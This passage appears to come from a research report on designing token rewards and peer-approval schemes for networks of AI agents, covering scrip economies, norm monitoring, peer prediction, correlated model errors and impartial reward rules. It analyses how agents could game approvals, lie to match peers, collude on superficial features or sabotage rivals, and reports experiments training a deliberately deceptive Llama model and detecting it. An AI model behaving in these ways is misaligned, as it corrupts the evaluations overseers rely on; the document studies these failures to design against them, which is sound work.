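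A designer who expects a crash can change prices instead of the token supply. Doubling the price of a job has the same effect as halving everyone's balance. If prices could float, they would probably rise as tokens became plentiful and so prevent a crash, but Kash and colleagues warn that floating prices bring speculation, booms and busts.

### Agents that ignore the threshold

The right supply of tokens also depends on how many agents work for reasons other than earning them. Kash and colleagues define *altruists* as agents that always volunteer, even when the requester can't pay. A few altruists make everyone else better off, but altruists have the same effect as extra tokens, so too many can cause a crash. In one example, each agent makes one request a day, can fill 1% of other agents' requests, and loses 0.1 units of utility for each job it does. With more than 1,145 altruists, every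 other agent does best never to work, no matter how many other agents there are. The altruists still provide some service, but Kash and colleagues found in 2007 that the others can end up worse off than they would be without altruists.

This could matter a lot for language-model agents, because developers train many of them to be helpful whether or not they get anything in return. A designer who assumed that every agent worked only for tokens could issue far too many for the agents that do respond to them.

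*Hoarders* want tokens for their own sake and never stop accepting work. They take tokens out of circulation, so the designer has to issue more to keep other agents supplied. They also prevent a crash, because somebody always wants the next token. An agent whose training counts each token as reward would behave much like a hoarder, so the satiation in the opening example need not affect it. But wanting tokens for their own sake also encourages cheating. Some contributors to SETI@home, a project that used volunteers' computers to search for signals from space, submitted fake results to climb its rankings, even though a higher rank brought them no service.

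### Paying agents to catch violations

The scrip model rewards any completed job, and the requester is assumed to know whether it got what it paid for. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) adapts the model to enforce rules. Agents post content on the web, and some of it, such as copyrighted images, breaks a norm. They pay a token to post, and earn tokens by checking one another's posts and finding violations.

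This scheme assumes that violations are objective, whereas the same four researchers' 2017 committee scheme allowed for honest disagreement about what breaks a norm. A monitor who checks a bad submission always detects the violation and can supply proof that others can verify in negligible time. Agents sign what they submit, and any agent can check any other. The norms may forbid single actions but not patterns of conduct over several steps.

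Suppose first that violations are accidental. A fraction $b$ of submissions is bad, and their authors gain nothing extra from them. The mechanism works as follows:

1. An agent that wants to post gives 1 token to a random agent that holds fewer than $k + 1/b$.
2. All agents with fewer than $k$ tokens volunteer to check the submission, and one of them, picked at random, does so at a cost of $\alpha$.
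3. If the submission is good, it goes online and the monitor earns nothing.
4. If it is bad, the system discards it, and a random agent with at least $1/b$ tokens pays the monitor $1/b$.

If one submission in five is bad, an agent earns 5 tokens for each bad one it discovers. A check therefore earns 1 token on average, which matches the price of posting. Transfers between random agents keep the total number of tokens constant. If a central bank collected and paid the tokens instead, the number in circulation would rise after a run of lucky discoveries and fall after a run of bad luck. The scheme doesn't fine offenders, because an agent that owed a fine could leave and return under another name.

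With enough sufficiently patient agents, this mechanism has an equilibrium with perfect enforcement, in which monitors check every submission and no violation gets through.

Perfect enforcement is impossible if agents can gain by deliberately breaking the norm. If monitors caught every attempt, no agent would try. Monitors earn only by finding violations, so they would then stop checking, and agents could again gain by breaking the norm.

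Alechina and colleagues therefore aim to make violations rare. Suppose that a good post is worth 1 to its author and a bad one is worth $v$, which is more than 1. The system waits until the agent has submitted its post and then orders a check with probability $1 - 1/v$. A bad post gets through with probability $1/v$, so on average it is worth $v \times 1/v = 1$, the same as a good one. The designer chooses a tolerable rate $b^*$ of bad submissions and pays monitors $1/b^*$ for each one they find. After an initial period, if the observed rate $\hat b$ moves well away from the target, the system changes how often it checks:

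$$\text{probability of a check} = 1 - \frac{b^*}{\hat b\,v}$$

With $v = 2$ and a target of 5% bad submissions, the system checks half of all submissions when the rate is on target. If 10% turn out to be bad, it checks 75%, and if only 4% are bad, it checks 37.5%. Checking less is meant to encourage violations, because monitors need some to find. At the target rate, half of the bad submissions go unchecked, so 2.5% of all submissions are violations that get through.

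The designer can make $b^*$ as small as they like, but very small values are awkward in practice. At a target of one in a thousand, a monitor would do about 1,000 checks for each payment, and some agent would need to hold the 1,000 tokens to pay it. The balance also depends on estimating $v$ correctly. If the system checks half of all submissions, an agent that values a bad post at 3 gets 1.5 on average from breaking the norm and will break it every time.

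The proofs apply to very large networks, so Alechina and colleagues ran simulations with smaller ones. They gave agents an average of 2 tokens, a threshold of 5 and a 20% rate of accidental violations. They then compared the share of agents holding each number of tokens with the share the theory predicts, and measured the gap as the distance between the two lists of shares. Over a million rounds, the gap stayed below 0.005 with 1,000 agents or more, and below 0.05 with 100. Even when every agent started with either 0 or 9 tokens, the network came close to the predicted shares after about five rounds per agent.

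The researchers also tried paying a monitor with 1 token from each of five agents instead of 5 from one. This spared agents sudden losses but left more of them with no tokens, which a larger supply could ease. The researchers programmed all these simulated agents to follow the threshold strategy, so the results show that the token economy is stable but not that real agents would choose to monitor.

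A peer-approval network could use this mechanism for offences that leave proof, such as leaking a password. But general approval of an agent's conduct comes with no proof that others can check, so paying for each reported fault would encourage agents to invent faults.

### Computing credits or cryptocurrency

An internal credit that buys a fixed amount of computing has a predictable value to an agent that needs computing. The operator can adjust the credit's price if agents start to save too much. But agents can become satiated, as described above, and the credit offers nothing to an agent whose owner already has plenty of computing.

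A tradable cryptocurrency is useful to almost any owner because it can buy things outside the network. An agent that has saved 90 tokens could sell them and still have a reason to earn more. But the market then determines how strong the incentive is. Suppose good work costs an agent's owner $4 and earns 10 tokens. If a token sells for $1, those tokens bring in $10. If the price falls to $0.30, they bring in $3, and the owner is better off letting the agent slack. If the price rises to $5, they bring in $50, but the higher price also increases the reward for work that only looks good.

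Trading also lets an agent buy good standing. If other members treat a large balance as evidence of good conduct, anyone with $100 can buy the balance an honest agent takes ten rounds to earn. Some designs count payments directly towards reputation. Kudos' *A Social Currency for AI Agents* describes a service through which agents send each other free daily approvals or tips in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the US dollar. Both count towards the same reputation score, so an owner with two agents could presumably raise one's score by having the other tip it.

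Tomašev and colleagues think a separate agent currency would partly insulate the rest of the economy from fast-moving agent markets. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading set off a sudden collapse in share prices. They don't think complete separation would be useful, since agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. They suggest some human oversight of exchanges between the agent currency and conventional money.

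AI Horde, a volunteer network that runs image and text models for anyone who asks, has an internal credit called *kudos*. According to the project's documentation page *Kudos*, volunteers called workers earn kudos for each job their machines complete, plus a small amount for every ten minutes they are available. A user's balance sets their starting place in the queue, though unusually demanding jobs require the full price in advance. *Epic AI Horde Documentation Update* reports that the project added a charge of 1 kudos per request to discourage users from splitting one prompt into several.

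Issuing more kudos does less harm than in the scrip model because a place in the queue is relative. If every balance doubled, the order of the queue would stay the same. But a newcomer starts behind everyone who has saved. Priority is also worth little when the network is quiet, since even users with no kudos then get quick service.

Workers on AI Horde leave most of the kudos they earn unspent, and most completed requests come from anonymous users, who start with none. The documentation lists altruism as one motive for working. AI Horde shows that a service can run on internal credits, but these facts make it weak evidence that the credits keep people working.

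### Transferable or bound to one agent

If agents can transfer tokens, they can pay each other for help, and an agent that wins approval can share its reward with the others it relied on. *The Kudos-based economy for the KoboldAI Horde*, the post that launched kudos, suggests using transfers to reward people who write documentation or help others. It also describes chat bots that could run a small peer-approval scheme among people, sending someone a little kudos whenever another member reacts to their message with a particular emoji.

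AI Horde allows gifts of kudos but bans their sale. Its creator explains in *What About Paid Services on Top of the AI Horde?* that sales would create perverse incentives and force developers to spend all their time fighting scams. He was ready to disable all transfers if necessary. Businesses may charge for services built on the network, provided they return as much computing as they use. The ban on sales may be hard to enforce, because the network records transfers of kudos but not payments made elsewhere, so a private sale looks the same as a gift.

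A token bound to one agent is better evidence of that agent's past conduct than a transferable one, but the agent can't use it to pay anyone else. The most detailed proposal of this kind is for AgentBound Tokens, which Chaffer (2025) likens to a birth certificate in *Governing the Agent-to-Agent Economy of Trust via Progressive Decentralization*. Each token would contain a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's hardware, software architecture and behaviour, and would be updated with live data, such as a self-driving car's navigation accuracy or audits of a hiring system for bias.

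The fingerprint creates a problem when a developer replaces an agent's model. Keeping the token valid gives the new model a reputation based on the old model's behaviour, but letting it lapse erases a good record with every upgrade, which gives developers a reason to delay improvements.

Chaffer also allows some of the trade that binding was meant to prevent. Markets could bundle the tokens of highly rated agents into tradable index tokens. A logistics agent could lease its safety-certified token to a delivery fleet, collecting fees while remaining liable for the fleet's conduct. The fleet would then operate on a reputation it paid for but did not earn. Liability gives the logistics agent a reason to choose its customers carefully, but only if the possible penalty is larger than the fees.

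Tokens can also move between agents without being freely transferable. In the monitoring scheme of Alechina and colleagues, tokens change hands only when the rules require it, so agents cannot lend them or give them away. A network could also give each agent credit to spend on computing and a separate, non-transferable score for past approval. Members could then trade credit but not reputation, although an owner could still sell an agent along with its score.

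### Fixed supply, growing supply and expiry

If the supply of tokens were fixed, the tokens that agents spend on computing would fund later rewards. Careless issuing could not cause a crash, but the scheme could pay out only what it had taken in, and agents who saved tokens would leave fewer for the others. The average balance would also fall as the network grew. Kash and colleagues would lower prices in response, so if the number of agents doubled, each job would cost half as much.

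They argue that newcomers should start with no tokens. If each new agent received free tokens, existing agents could spend theirs, leave and rejoin to collect more. This conflicts with a proposal by Tomašev and colleagues to give every user the same initial amount of agent currency, so that their agents can bid for computing and other shared resources on equal terms. Equal grants would be safe only if the network could tell which agents belong to the same user. Even then, they might not produce equality, because more capable agents may bid more skilfully, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge.

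A growing supply lets a network pay for good work in every round, whatever agents have spent. The ten-agent scheme issues 100 tokens a round. If each agent earns 10, spends 9 and saves 1, and the operator retires the tokens spent, good work stops being worthwhile after about 80 rounds. To prevent this, the operator would have to raise the price of computing or issue fewer tokens. Either change would let agents buy less computing for each round of good work, and an agent that expects a price rise has a reason to spend early.

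Making tokens expire limits saving without changing prices. If tokens expire after five rounds, an agent that earns 10 a round can never hold more than 50. Even at that limit, the next 10 are worth at least 5 to an agent that can spend 9 or 10 a round, so it still has a reason to do good work. But the agent can't save for anything that costs more than 50 tokens, and it may spend tokens that are about to expire on computing it doesn't need.

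Kudos never expire, partly so that workers can earn them while their machines are idle and spend them later on a large batch of images. Chaffer's tokens would decay if the agent stopped contributing, which would reduce its influence over the network. Expiry is harsher for agents that have to pay for their own operation, because it shrinks the reserve that lets a good worker survive a few mistaken judgements by its peers.

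## Getting honest approvals without knowing the truth

Tokens can only reward good work if approvers can tell it from bad, and judging carefully takes effort. Judging took no effort in the ten-agent example, but an agent that checks another's code has to use computing power to read and run it. Approving without looking takes almost none. Slashdot, a news site where users earn "karma" points for moderating comments, has had this problem with people. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) reports that the site's staff sometimes saw ratings come in faster than anyone could have read the comments.

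A network therefore has to pay approvers for judging, and it has to base that payment on comparing approvers with one another. Payment rules that use such comparisons to reward honest reports are called *peer prediction*. A flat fee won't work, because an approver collects it whether or not it checked the work. Asking other members to rate the approvals doesn't solve the problem either because, as Miller and colleagues point out, somebody then has to motivate the members who rate the ratings. If the network could look up ground truth for every job, it wouldn't need approvers. A later section covers occasional checks.

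### Why paying for agreement fails

The obvious rule, which pays an approver 1 token whenever its verdict matches another approver's on the same job, pays more for approving everything than for checking honestly. Suppose approvers who check a job judge it correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two honest approvers match when both are right or both are wrong, so each earns an average of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 tokens per job. If both approve everything without looking, they always match and each earns 1 token per job.

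Looking at a job adds little to an agent's reward, even when all the other approvers are honest. Honest approvers approve 62% of jobs (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), so an agent that approves everything without looking earns 0.62 tokens. Looking raises this by only 0.06 tokens, which is not worth it if the effort costs 0.1 tokens.

When good jobs are more common, an approver may do better to lie even after it has looked. Suppose 90% of jobs are good and an approver reads one as bad. Approvers misread 18% of all jobs as bad (0.9 × 0.2) and correctly read 8% as bad (0.1 × 0.8), so the chance that this job is actually good is 18/26. An honest peer will approve it with probability

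$$\frac{18}{26} \times 0.8 + \frac{8}{26} \times 0.2 \approx 0.62$$

The approver therefore earns 0.62 on average by approving a job it believes is bad, and 0.38 by reporting what it saw. With these approvers, lying earns more than honesty whenever more than 80% of jobs are good. Rewarding agreement would therefore suppress warnings in a network that mostly behaves well.

### Paying for what a verdict predicts

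Miller and colleagues proposed paying an approver for how well its verdict predicts a peer's. The designer has to know how common good jobs are and how accurately approvers judge them. From these, the system calculates how likely a peer is to approve, given the approver's own verdict. In the 90% example, the probability is 0.784 if the approver reports "good" and 0.615 if it reports "bad". The system then pays the approver the logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the peer's report. This formula is a *proper scoring rule*, which means a forecaster expects to earn the most by giving its true probabilities.

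An approver that read the job as bad believes that its peer will approve with probability 0.615. Its expected payments are:

- for honestly reporting "bad": 0.615 ln 0.615 + 0.385 ln 0.385 = −0.67
- for falsely reporting "good": 0.615 ln 0.784 + 0.385 ln 0.216 = −0.74

An honest report now earns more, even though the peer will probably disagree with it. The honest report is still the best one if the designer adds a constant to make the payments positive, or multiplies them all to cover the cost of effort. Here looking raises the average payment by only about 0.019, so if looking costs 0.1 tokens, the designer has to multiply payments by more than 5.3. A larger multiplier can also outweigh other motives for lying, such as a small bribe or the 1.1 tokens an agent gains in the ten-agent scheme by withholding all nine of its approvals.

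The network can reward honest approvals without issuing new tokens. When there are at least three approvers, Miller and colleagues subtract from each one's payment the payment of another approver whose score it cannot influence, so that all the payments sum to zero. The average approver then earns nothing from judging, and approvers that know they are less accurate than their peers expect to lose tokens, so the network may have to require them to take part.

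Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, but blanket approval is also an equilibrium and pays more. If everyone approves everything, each approver earns ln 0.784 = −0.24 per job, compared with an average of −0.56 for honest reporting. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that when two approvers each give a yes-or-no verdict on a single job, any rule that asks only for verdicts and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

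The method also relies on approvers accepting the designer's probabilities. An approver that knows a job came from a careless agent will expect fewer approvals than those probabilities imply, and may adjust its verdict to compensate. Miller and colleagues suggest letting approvers report such beliefs, preferably before they see the job.

### Asking for a forecast as well

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, removes the need for the designer to know these probabilities. Each approver gives a verdict and also forecasts what share of approvers will give each verdict. Its verdict then earns

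$$\ln \frac{\text{actual share of approvers who gave this verdict}}{\text{average forecast of that share}}$$

where the average is a geometric mean. A verdict therefore pays well if it turns out to be more common than approvers expected. Approvers earn a separate score for the accuracy of their forecasts.

Suppose many approvers judge a bad job in the 90% example. About 80% of them disapprove, but because bad jobs are rare, their average forecast of that share is only 0.343. Disapproving therefore earns ln(0.8/0.343) = 0.85, while approving earns −1.17. An approver that reads a job as bad doesn't know that it is bad, since there is still an 18/26 chance that the job is good, in which case disapproving earns −0.19 and approving earns 0.07. Averaged over both possibilities, disapproving earns 0.13 and approving earns −0.31, so the approver should still be honest.

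In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) explain that honesty is the highest-paying equilibrium under this rule only as the number of approvers per job grows without limit, and the ten-agent network has only nine. A later version, the robust Bayesian Truth Serum, works for small groups, but approvers can earn the maximum if they all give the same verdict every time. Shnayder and colleagues add that people are bad at reasoning about probabilities. Language-model approvers can at least produce forecasts easily, though these may be inaccurate.

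### Subtracting agreement on unrelated jobs

Dasgupta and Ghosh use the fact that approvers usually judge several jobs. Their rule, in its simplest form, pays approver A as follows:

1. The system picks a job that both A and another approver, B, have judged. A earns 1 if their verdicts match.
2. The system picks a second job that A judged and a third that B judged. A loses 1 if those two verdicts match.

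Approvers must not know which jobs the system will use for which step, or whom it will compare them with.

If everyone approves everything, verdicts always match on both shared and unrelated jobs, so approvers earn 1 − 1 = 0. When 70% of jobs are good, honest approvers match on 68% of shared jobs. They match on unrelated jobs with probability 0.62² + 0.38² = 0.53, so they earn 0.68 − 0.53 = 0.15.

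The rule also works when 90% of jobs are good. A peer approves 74% of jobs overall, but only 62% of those an honest approver reads as bad. Approving such a job therefore earns 0.62 − 0.74 = −0.12, while disapproving earns 0.38 − 0.26 = 0.12.

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that an approver who looks at a job judges it better than a coin toss would, and that nobody can tell jobs apart before looking. They prove that careful, honest judging is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more, even if some approvers are more accurate than others. Approving everything is still an equilibrium, because looking takes effort and earns nothing when everyone else approves everything. Approvers could also earn the same 0.15 if they all reported the opposite of what they saw, but they would have to coordinate and would gain nothing over honest reporting. If there is any chance that each job has a trusted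 approver who judges it honestly and better than a coin toss, the honest outcome becomes essentially the only equilibrium, even if the designer doesn't know who the trusted approvers are.

It is less clear whether real approvers would settle on the honest outcome just because it pays more. According to Shnayder and colleagues, experiments with people have produced conflicting results on how often participants drift into uninformative reporting. In a simulation where higher-earning strategies spread, honesty was significantly more stable under rules that made it the best-paid outcome.

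The incentive to look also weakens as agents behave better. Under this rule, an approver that doesn't look earns nothing on average when its peers are honest, so the whole payment for honesty is its reward for looking:

| Share of jobs that are good | Average payment for an honest verdict | Multiplier needed if looking costs 0.1 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.151 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 0.065 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 0.007 | 14 |

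If every job were good, no multiplier would be large enough. The norm-monitoring scheme in the previous section has a similar problem, because its monitors need some violations to find.

Another problem is that approvers in a peer-approval network are also the workers, which violates peer prediction's assumption that an agent's report affects its welfare only through the payment for judging. In the ten-agent scheme with 70% good work, the average agent earns 10 tokens for its job and spends 2.8 on effort, leaving 7.2. Judging nine jobs under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule adds about 1.4, for a total of 8.6. But if everyone slacks and approves everything, each agent keeps all 10. To make honesty pay better, the designer would have to more than double the payment for judging, even if checking the work took no effort.

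The proofs also assume that each additional token is worth the same to an agent, which is false for one that has saved more than it can soon use or is about to run out. Miller and colleagues suggest paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, or averaging an approver's score over comparisons with many peers so that luck matters less. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for rules under which honesty gives an agent the best chance of scoring above any given threshold, so that honesty is best for any agent that prefers more tokens to fewer.

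### When yes or no is not enough

An approver usually learns more about a job than a yes-or-no verdict can express. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) shows that this can undermine honesty about borderline work. Suppose approvers should approve any job they rate above 0.7. An approver that rates a job at 0.69 may expect most of its peers to approve it, and so have a reason to approve it too. The paper identifies which thresholds avoid this problem under several payment rules.

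Allowing more grades can reward approvers for merging neighbouring ones. Suppose approvers grade jobs from 1 to 5, and a 2 from one approver makes a 3 from another more likely than usual. If the rule rewards only exact matches, approvers can earn more by reporting 2 whenever they think a job deserves a 2 or a 3. Shnayder and colleagues looked for this incentive in 325,523 grades that students on 17 online courses gave one another. Merging would increase rewards on about two-thirds of the questions with three possible grades and on every question with more than three.

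Their solution, *Correlated Agreement*, changes what counts as a match. For each pair of grades $i$ and $j$, it uses the difference

$$\Delta_{ij} = P(i, j) - P(i)\,P(j)$$

where $P(i,j)$ is the probability that two approvers of the same job see $i$ and $j$, and $P(i)P(j)$ is the probability of that pair on unrelated jobs. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is positive, the pair counts as a match. A 2 and a 3 would then match, but a 1 and a 5 would not. The payment is again 1 for a match on a shared job, minus 1 for a match on unrelated jobs. With only two verdicts, this is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

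Shnayder and colleagues prove that no combination of strategies pays more than honesty under Correlated Agreement, and that any strategy that ignores the job pays strictly less. Some dishonest strategies can still pay as much as honesty. If two grades match exactly the same set of other grades, an approver can report either one without losing anything. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) states that this cannot happen when no two rows or columns of the table of matches are identical.

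The designer needs to know only which pairs of grades are positively correlated, and can estimate this from reports on many similar jobs. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) extends the method to dissimilar jobs by estimating these correlations separately for each job. This requires many approvers per job, and in the paper's procedure every agent reviews every job.

### Approvers that agree about the wrong thing

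All these rules reward approvers for information they share, even if it isn't about quality. Suppose half of all jobs come with a neat summary, which every approver can spot at a glance. If they all approve the jobs with summaries and reject the rest, their verdicts always match on shared jobs and match half the time on unrelated ones. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per verdict, over three times the 0.15 they would earn by judging quality, and they avoid the effort of examining the work.

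Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) made this objection to peer prediction in general in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. They showed that checking some reports against a trusted evaluation, and paying for the rest unconditionally, gives stronger guarantees with fewer checks than many peer-prediction rules that also use them.

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) offers a partial fix that uses no checks. Approvers give their own verdict and, optionally, predict the verdict of somebody who made less effort. The mechanism uses these answers to distinguish careful judgements from careless ones. This works only if careful approvers can predict what careless ones would say. For example, an approver that has run a program and found a bug can probably tell that the code looks fine at first sight.

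Language models may not need to coordinate on a superficial feature, because they often make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

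Approvers that use models from different companies may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. The figure was 99.87% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so using better models may not make approvers more independent.

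These rules still reward sincere reports when approvers share errors, but they pay more for a common mistake than for the truth. Suppose 70% of jobs are good, and nine of the ten approvers are copies of one model that all misread the same 20% of jobs. Two copies always match on shared jobs and match on about 53% of unrelated ones, so each earns 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 when the system compares them. If the tenth approver never makes a mistake, it matches a copy on 80% of shared jobs and about 55% of unrelated ones, so it earns 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25.

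If the tenth approver can predict the copies' mistakes, it does best to repeat them. If it can't, and tokens pay for computing, the network will gradually replace it with more copies. Either way, the network could lose a lot of useful information. On 98.4% of questions in the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The correct answer was often a minority view, and these payments discourage approvers from reporting minority views.

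### Tests with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to written answers, which rarely match word for word. Several participant models answer the same question, and a separate "expert" model, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely one participant's answer $A_t$ is before and after it reads another's answer $A_s$. The participant that wrote $A_s$ then scores

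$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

averaged over all the other answers and experts. If reading an answer doubles the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.4, its author scores ln 2 = 0.69. An answer that tells the expert nothing scores 0.

If all the models share the same prior beliefs about what others will answer, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when prior beliefs differ, if there are enough participants and experts and their beliefs are drawn from the same population. In a large and varied pool, a lie aimed at one expert's beliefs is less likely to be rewarded, but adding copies of one model doesn't make the pool more varied.

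To test the score as a training reward, they first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high scores, using 120,000 pairs and no correct answers. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects. Four copies of the Llama model acted as participants, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert had only 135 million parameters. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than training on the direct judgements of a 7-billion-parameter model.

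In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues measured how well scores distinguished honest participants from deceptive ones. Language-model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the size of the expert, and did better as the gap widened. This may be because a judge has to decide which answer is right, so a stronger model can persuade it, whereas the expert only has to predict what another participant wrote. Peer prediction takes more compute, at 20 to 80 GPU hours to compare two 8-billion-parameter models on the full set of questions, while a judge takes 10 to 30 GPU hours to evaluate one.

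These results suggest that a weak model could help score much stronger approvers. But the theorems cover only a participant that lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues call collusion an open problem on which they have only initial results. Models that share a misconception could produce the same pattern as colluders, since each one's wrong answer would help the expert predict the others'.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) also scores outputs by how much information they share. Its measure adds up the positive values of $\Delta_{ij}$, and this sum equals what honest approvers earn under Correlated Agreement. The researchers altered outputs in ways meant to game the evaluation, then tested how often a faithful output scored higher than a problematic one. This happened more than 70% of the time with their measure and 54% to 67% of the time with language-model judges, compared with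 50% for guessing.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) describes the design closest to a peer-approval scheme. One model, the generator, answers questions, and several others judge whether each answer is correct. The judges earn rewards according to how their reports compare with one another's, and the generator learns to give answers that most of them accept. Neither reward requires ground truth, so if the judges share a misconception, the generator will learn it too, and the judges will earn rewards for approving it.

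## Combining approvals into credit

Approvers need less pay to judge honestly if they gain nothing by lying. In the ten-agent scheme, an agent can still raise its own pay from 10 tokens to 11.1 by withholding its approvals. A designer can remove this incentive by changing the aggregation rule.

*Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) surveys systems in which the competitors for a prize also decide who wins. In the studies it cites, employees gave their coworkers lower grades when competing with them for promotion, and participants in laboratory contests sabotaged one another whether they were making art or labelling envelopes. Language-model agents might be less inclined to sabotage their peers by default, but training that counts tokens as reward would push them towards it.

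### Making an agent's reports irrelevant to its own pay

An aggregation rule is *impartial* if nothing an agent reports about others can change its own reward. The simplest impartial rule for the ten-agent scheme sets aside 10 tokens for each agent and pays out the fraction of its peers that approve:

$$t_i = 10 \times \frac{a_i}{9}$$

The scheme destroys any tokens it doesn't pay out. If all ten agents work well and approve honestly, each earns 10 tokens, as before. If one agent withholds its nine approvals, it still earns 10, but the others each earn only 8.9 and the scheme destroys the remaining 10 tokens. If one agent slacks, it earns nothing and the others each earn 10 instead of 11.1.

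Under this rule, if approvers judge correctly with probability $p$, good work earns $10p$ tokens on average and slacking earns $10(1-p)$. Good work takes effort worth 4 tokens, so an agent gains more from it than from slacking only if $p$ is above 0.7.

Impartiality makes lying pointless but doesn't make honesty worthwhile, so the scheme still has to pay approvers for careful judging.

The rule also protects an agent's token balance but not how much that balance can buy. Suppose the network has 100 units of computing each round and divides them in proportion to the tokens agents spend. An agent that withholds its approvals has 10 of the 90 tokens in circulation, so it gets 11.1 units, which brings back the original flaw. To avoid this, the network would have to sell computing at a fixed price, so that an agent gains nothing when its rivals are poorer.

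### Paying out the whole pool

Destroying tokens is harmless if the operator can issue more at no cost, but it is a loss if the pool is a fixed amount of money or computing. Scaling up all the payments to use the whole pool doesn't solve this, because it makes each agent's pay depend on the total again, and so on its own reports.

De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008), in *Impartial division of a dollar*, asked when a group can divide a whole sum impartially. Each member reports how much the others deserve relative to one another and says nothing about itself. Besides impartiality, they require the rule to choose a division that agrees with every report, if one exists.

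With three members, only one rule meets both requirements, and it usually wastes money. Suppose A, B and C are dividing 100 tokens:

- A reports that B deserves twice as much as C.
- B reports that A and C deserve the same.
- C reports that A and B deserve the same.

The rule pays each member the share that the other two members' reports imply. The reports of B and C imply equal shares for all three members, so A gets 33.3 tokens. The reports of A and C imply shares in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1, so B gets 40. The reports of A and B imply a ratio of 1 : 2 : 1, so C gets 25. These payments add up to 98.3, and the remaining 1.7 tokens go to nobody.

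No other rule is possible because A could have sent a report consistent with the other two, and the rule would then have had to pay A the share those two reports imply. Since A's report cannot change A's share, A must get that amount whatever it reports. The same is true for B and C. The payments add up to the full sum only if all three reports are consistent.

De Clippel and colleagues prove that, in a group of four or more members, an impartial rule can follow any consensus and always pay out the full sum. Their rule divides the sum into equal pots, one for each member. It shares each member's pot among the others without using that member's report, and the member keeps whatever is left.

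The same construction works for approvals in the ten-agent scheme:

1. The scheme splits its 100 tokens into ten pots of 10, one for each agent.
2. From agent A's pot, each of the other nine agents gets 10/9 tokens times the fraction of the remaining eight agents that approve of it. A's own approvals don't count.
3. A keeps the rest of its pot.

If everyone works well and approves honestly, each agent earns 10 tokens. If one agent slacks, it earns nothing and the other nine earn 11.1 each, as in the original scheme. However, an agent can no longer raise its pay by withholding approvals. With accurate approvers, good work always adds 10 tokens to an agent's pay.

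Letting agents keep leftover tokens has two drawbacks. First, if all ten agents slack and their peers honestly disapprove, each still keeps its whole pot of 10. Second, an agent gains when others fail. It cannot profit by withholding approval from a competitor, but if it secretly spoils the competitor's work so that everyone disapproves, it keeps 1.1 more tokens. Destroying the leftovers removes this incentive for sabotage, which may justify the waste.

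De Clippel and colleagues also describe rules that pay out the full sum only when the reports are completely consistent. They think this gives a group a strong incentive to discuss its differences until it agrees. Among AI agents, the same incentive could lead approvers to settle on a convenient story about who did well.

### Choosing a single winner

A network may have an award that it cannot divide, such as a bonus for the best agent of the round or a place on a panel of trusted approvers. Giving it to the agent with the most nominations isn't impartial. In an example from Olckers and Walsh, agents *b* and *c* are tied for a prize, and one of *b*'s nominations comes from *c*. If *c* withdraws that nomination, *c* wins outright.

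Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, looked for impartial ways to pick a winner when each member of a group nominates one other. One option is to name a default winner in advance and ignore its vote. Any other member wins if it gets a majority of the remaining votes, and otherwise the default member wins. No member's vote affects its own chances of winning, but the default member can win without a single nomination.

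Their more balanced *partition method* uses districts. In a network of ten agents, agents 1 to 5 could form one district and agents 6 to 10 another, with agent 1 as the default winner:

1. An agent becomes a local winner if at least three members of its own district nominate it. Agent 1's vote doesn't count at this stage.
2. If there are two local winners, the one with more nominations from the other eight agents takes the prize. If there is only one, it wins automatically.
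3. If there is no local winner, agent 1 wins.

Suppose agents 3, 4 and 5 nominate agent 2, and agents 6, 8 and 9 nominate agent 7. Both are local winners. If agents 1 and 10 also nominate agent 2, it wins by five votes to three. This count excludes the votes of agents 2 and 7, so neither can help itself by how it votes.

Holzman and Moulin prove that no impartial rule can guarantee both that an agent with no nominations never wins and that an agent nominated by everyone else always wins. Lotteries don't remove the conflict. If an impartial lottery treats all agents alike and never picks one without nominations, an agent nominated by all nine others in a network of ten wins only 90% of the time.

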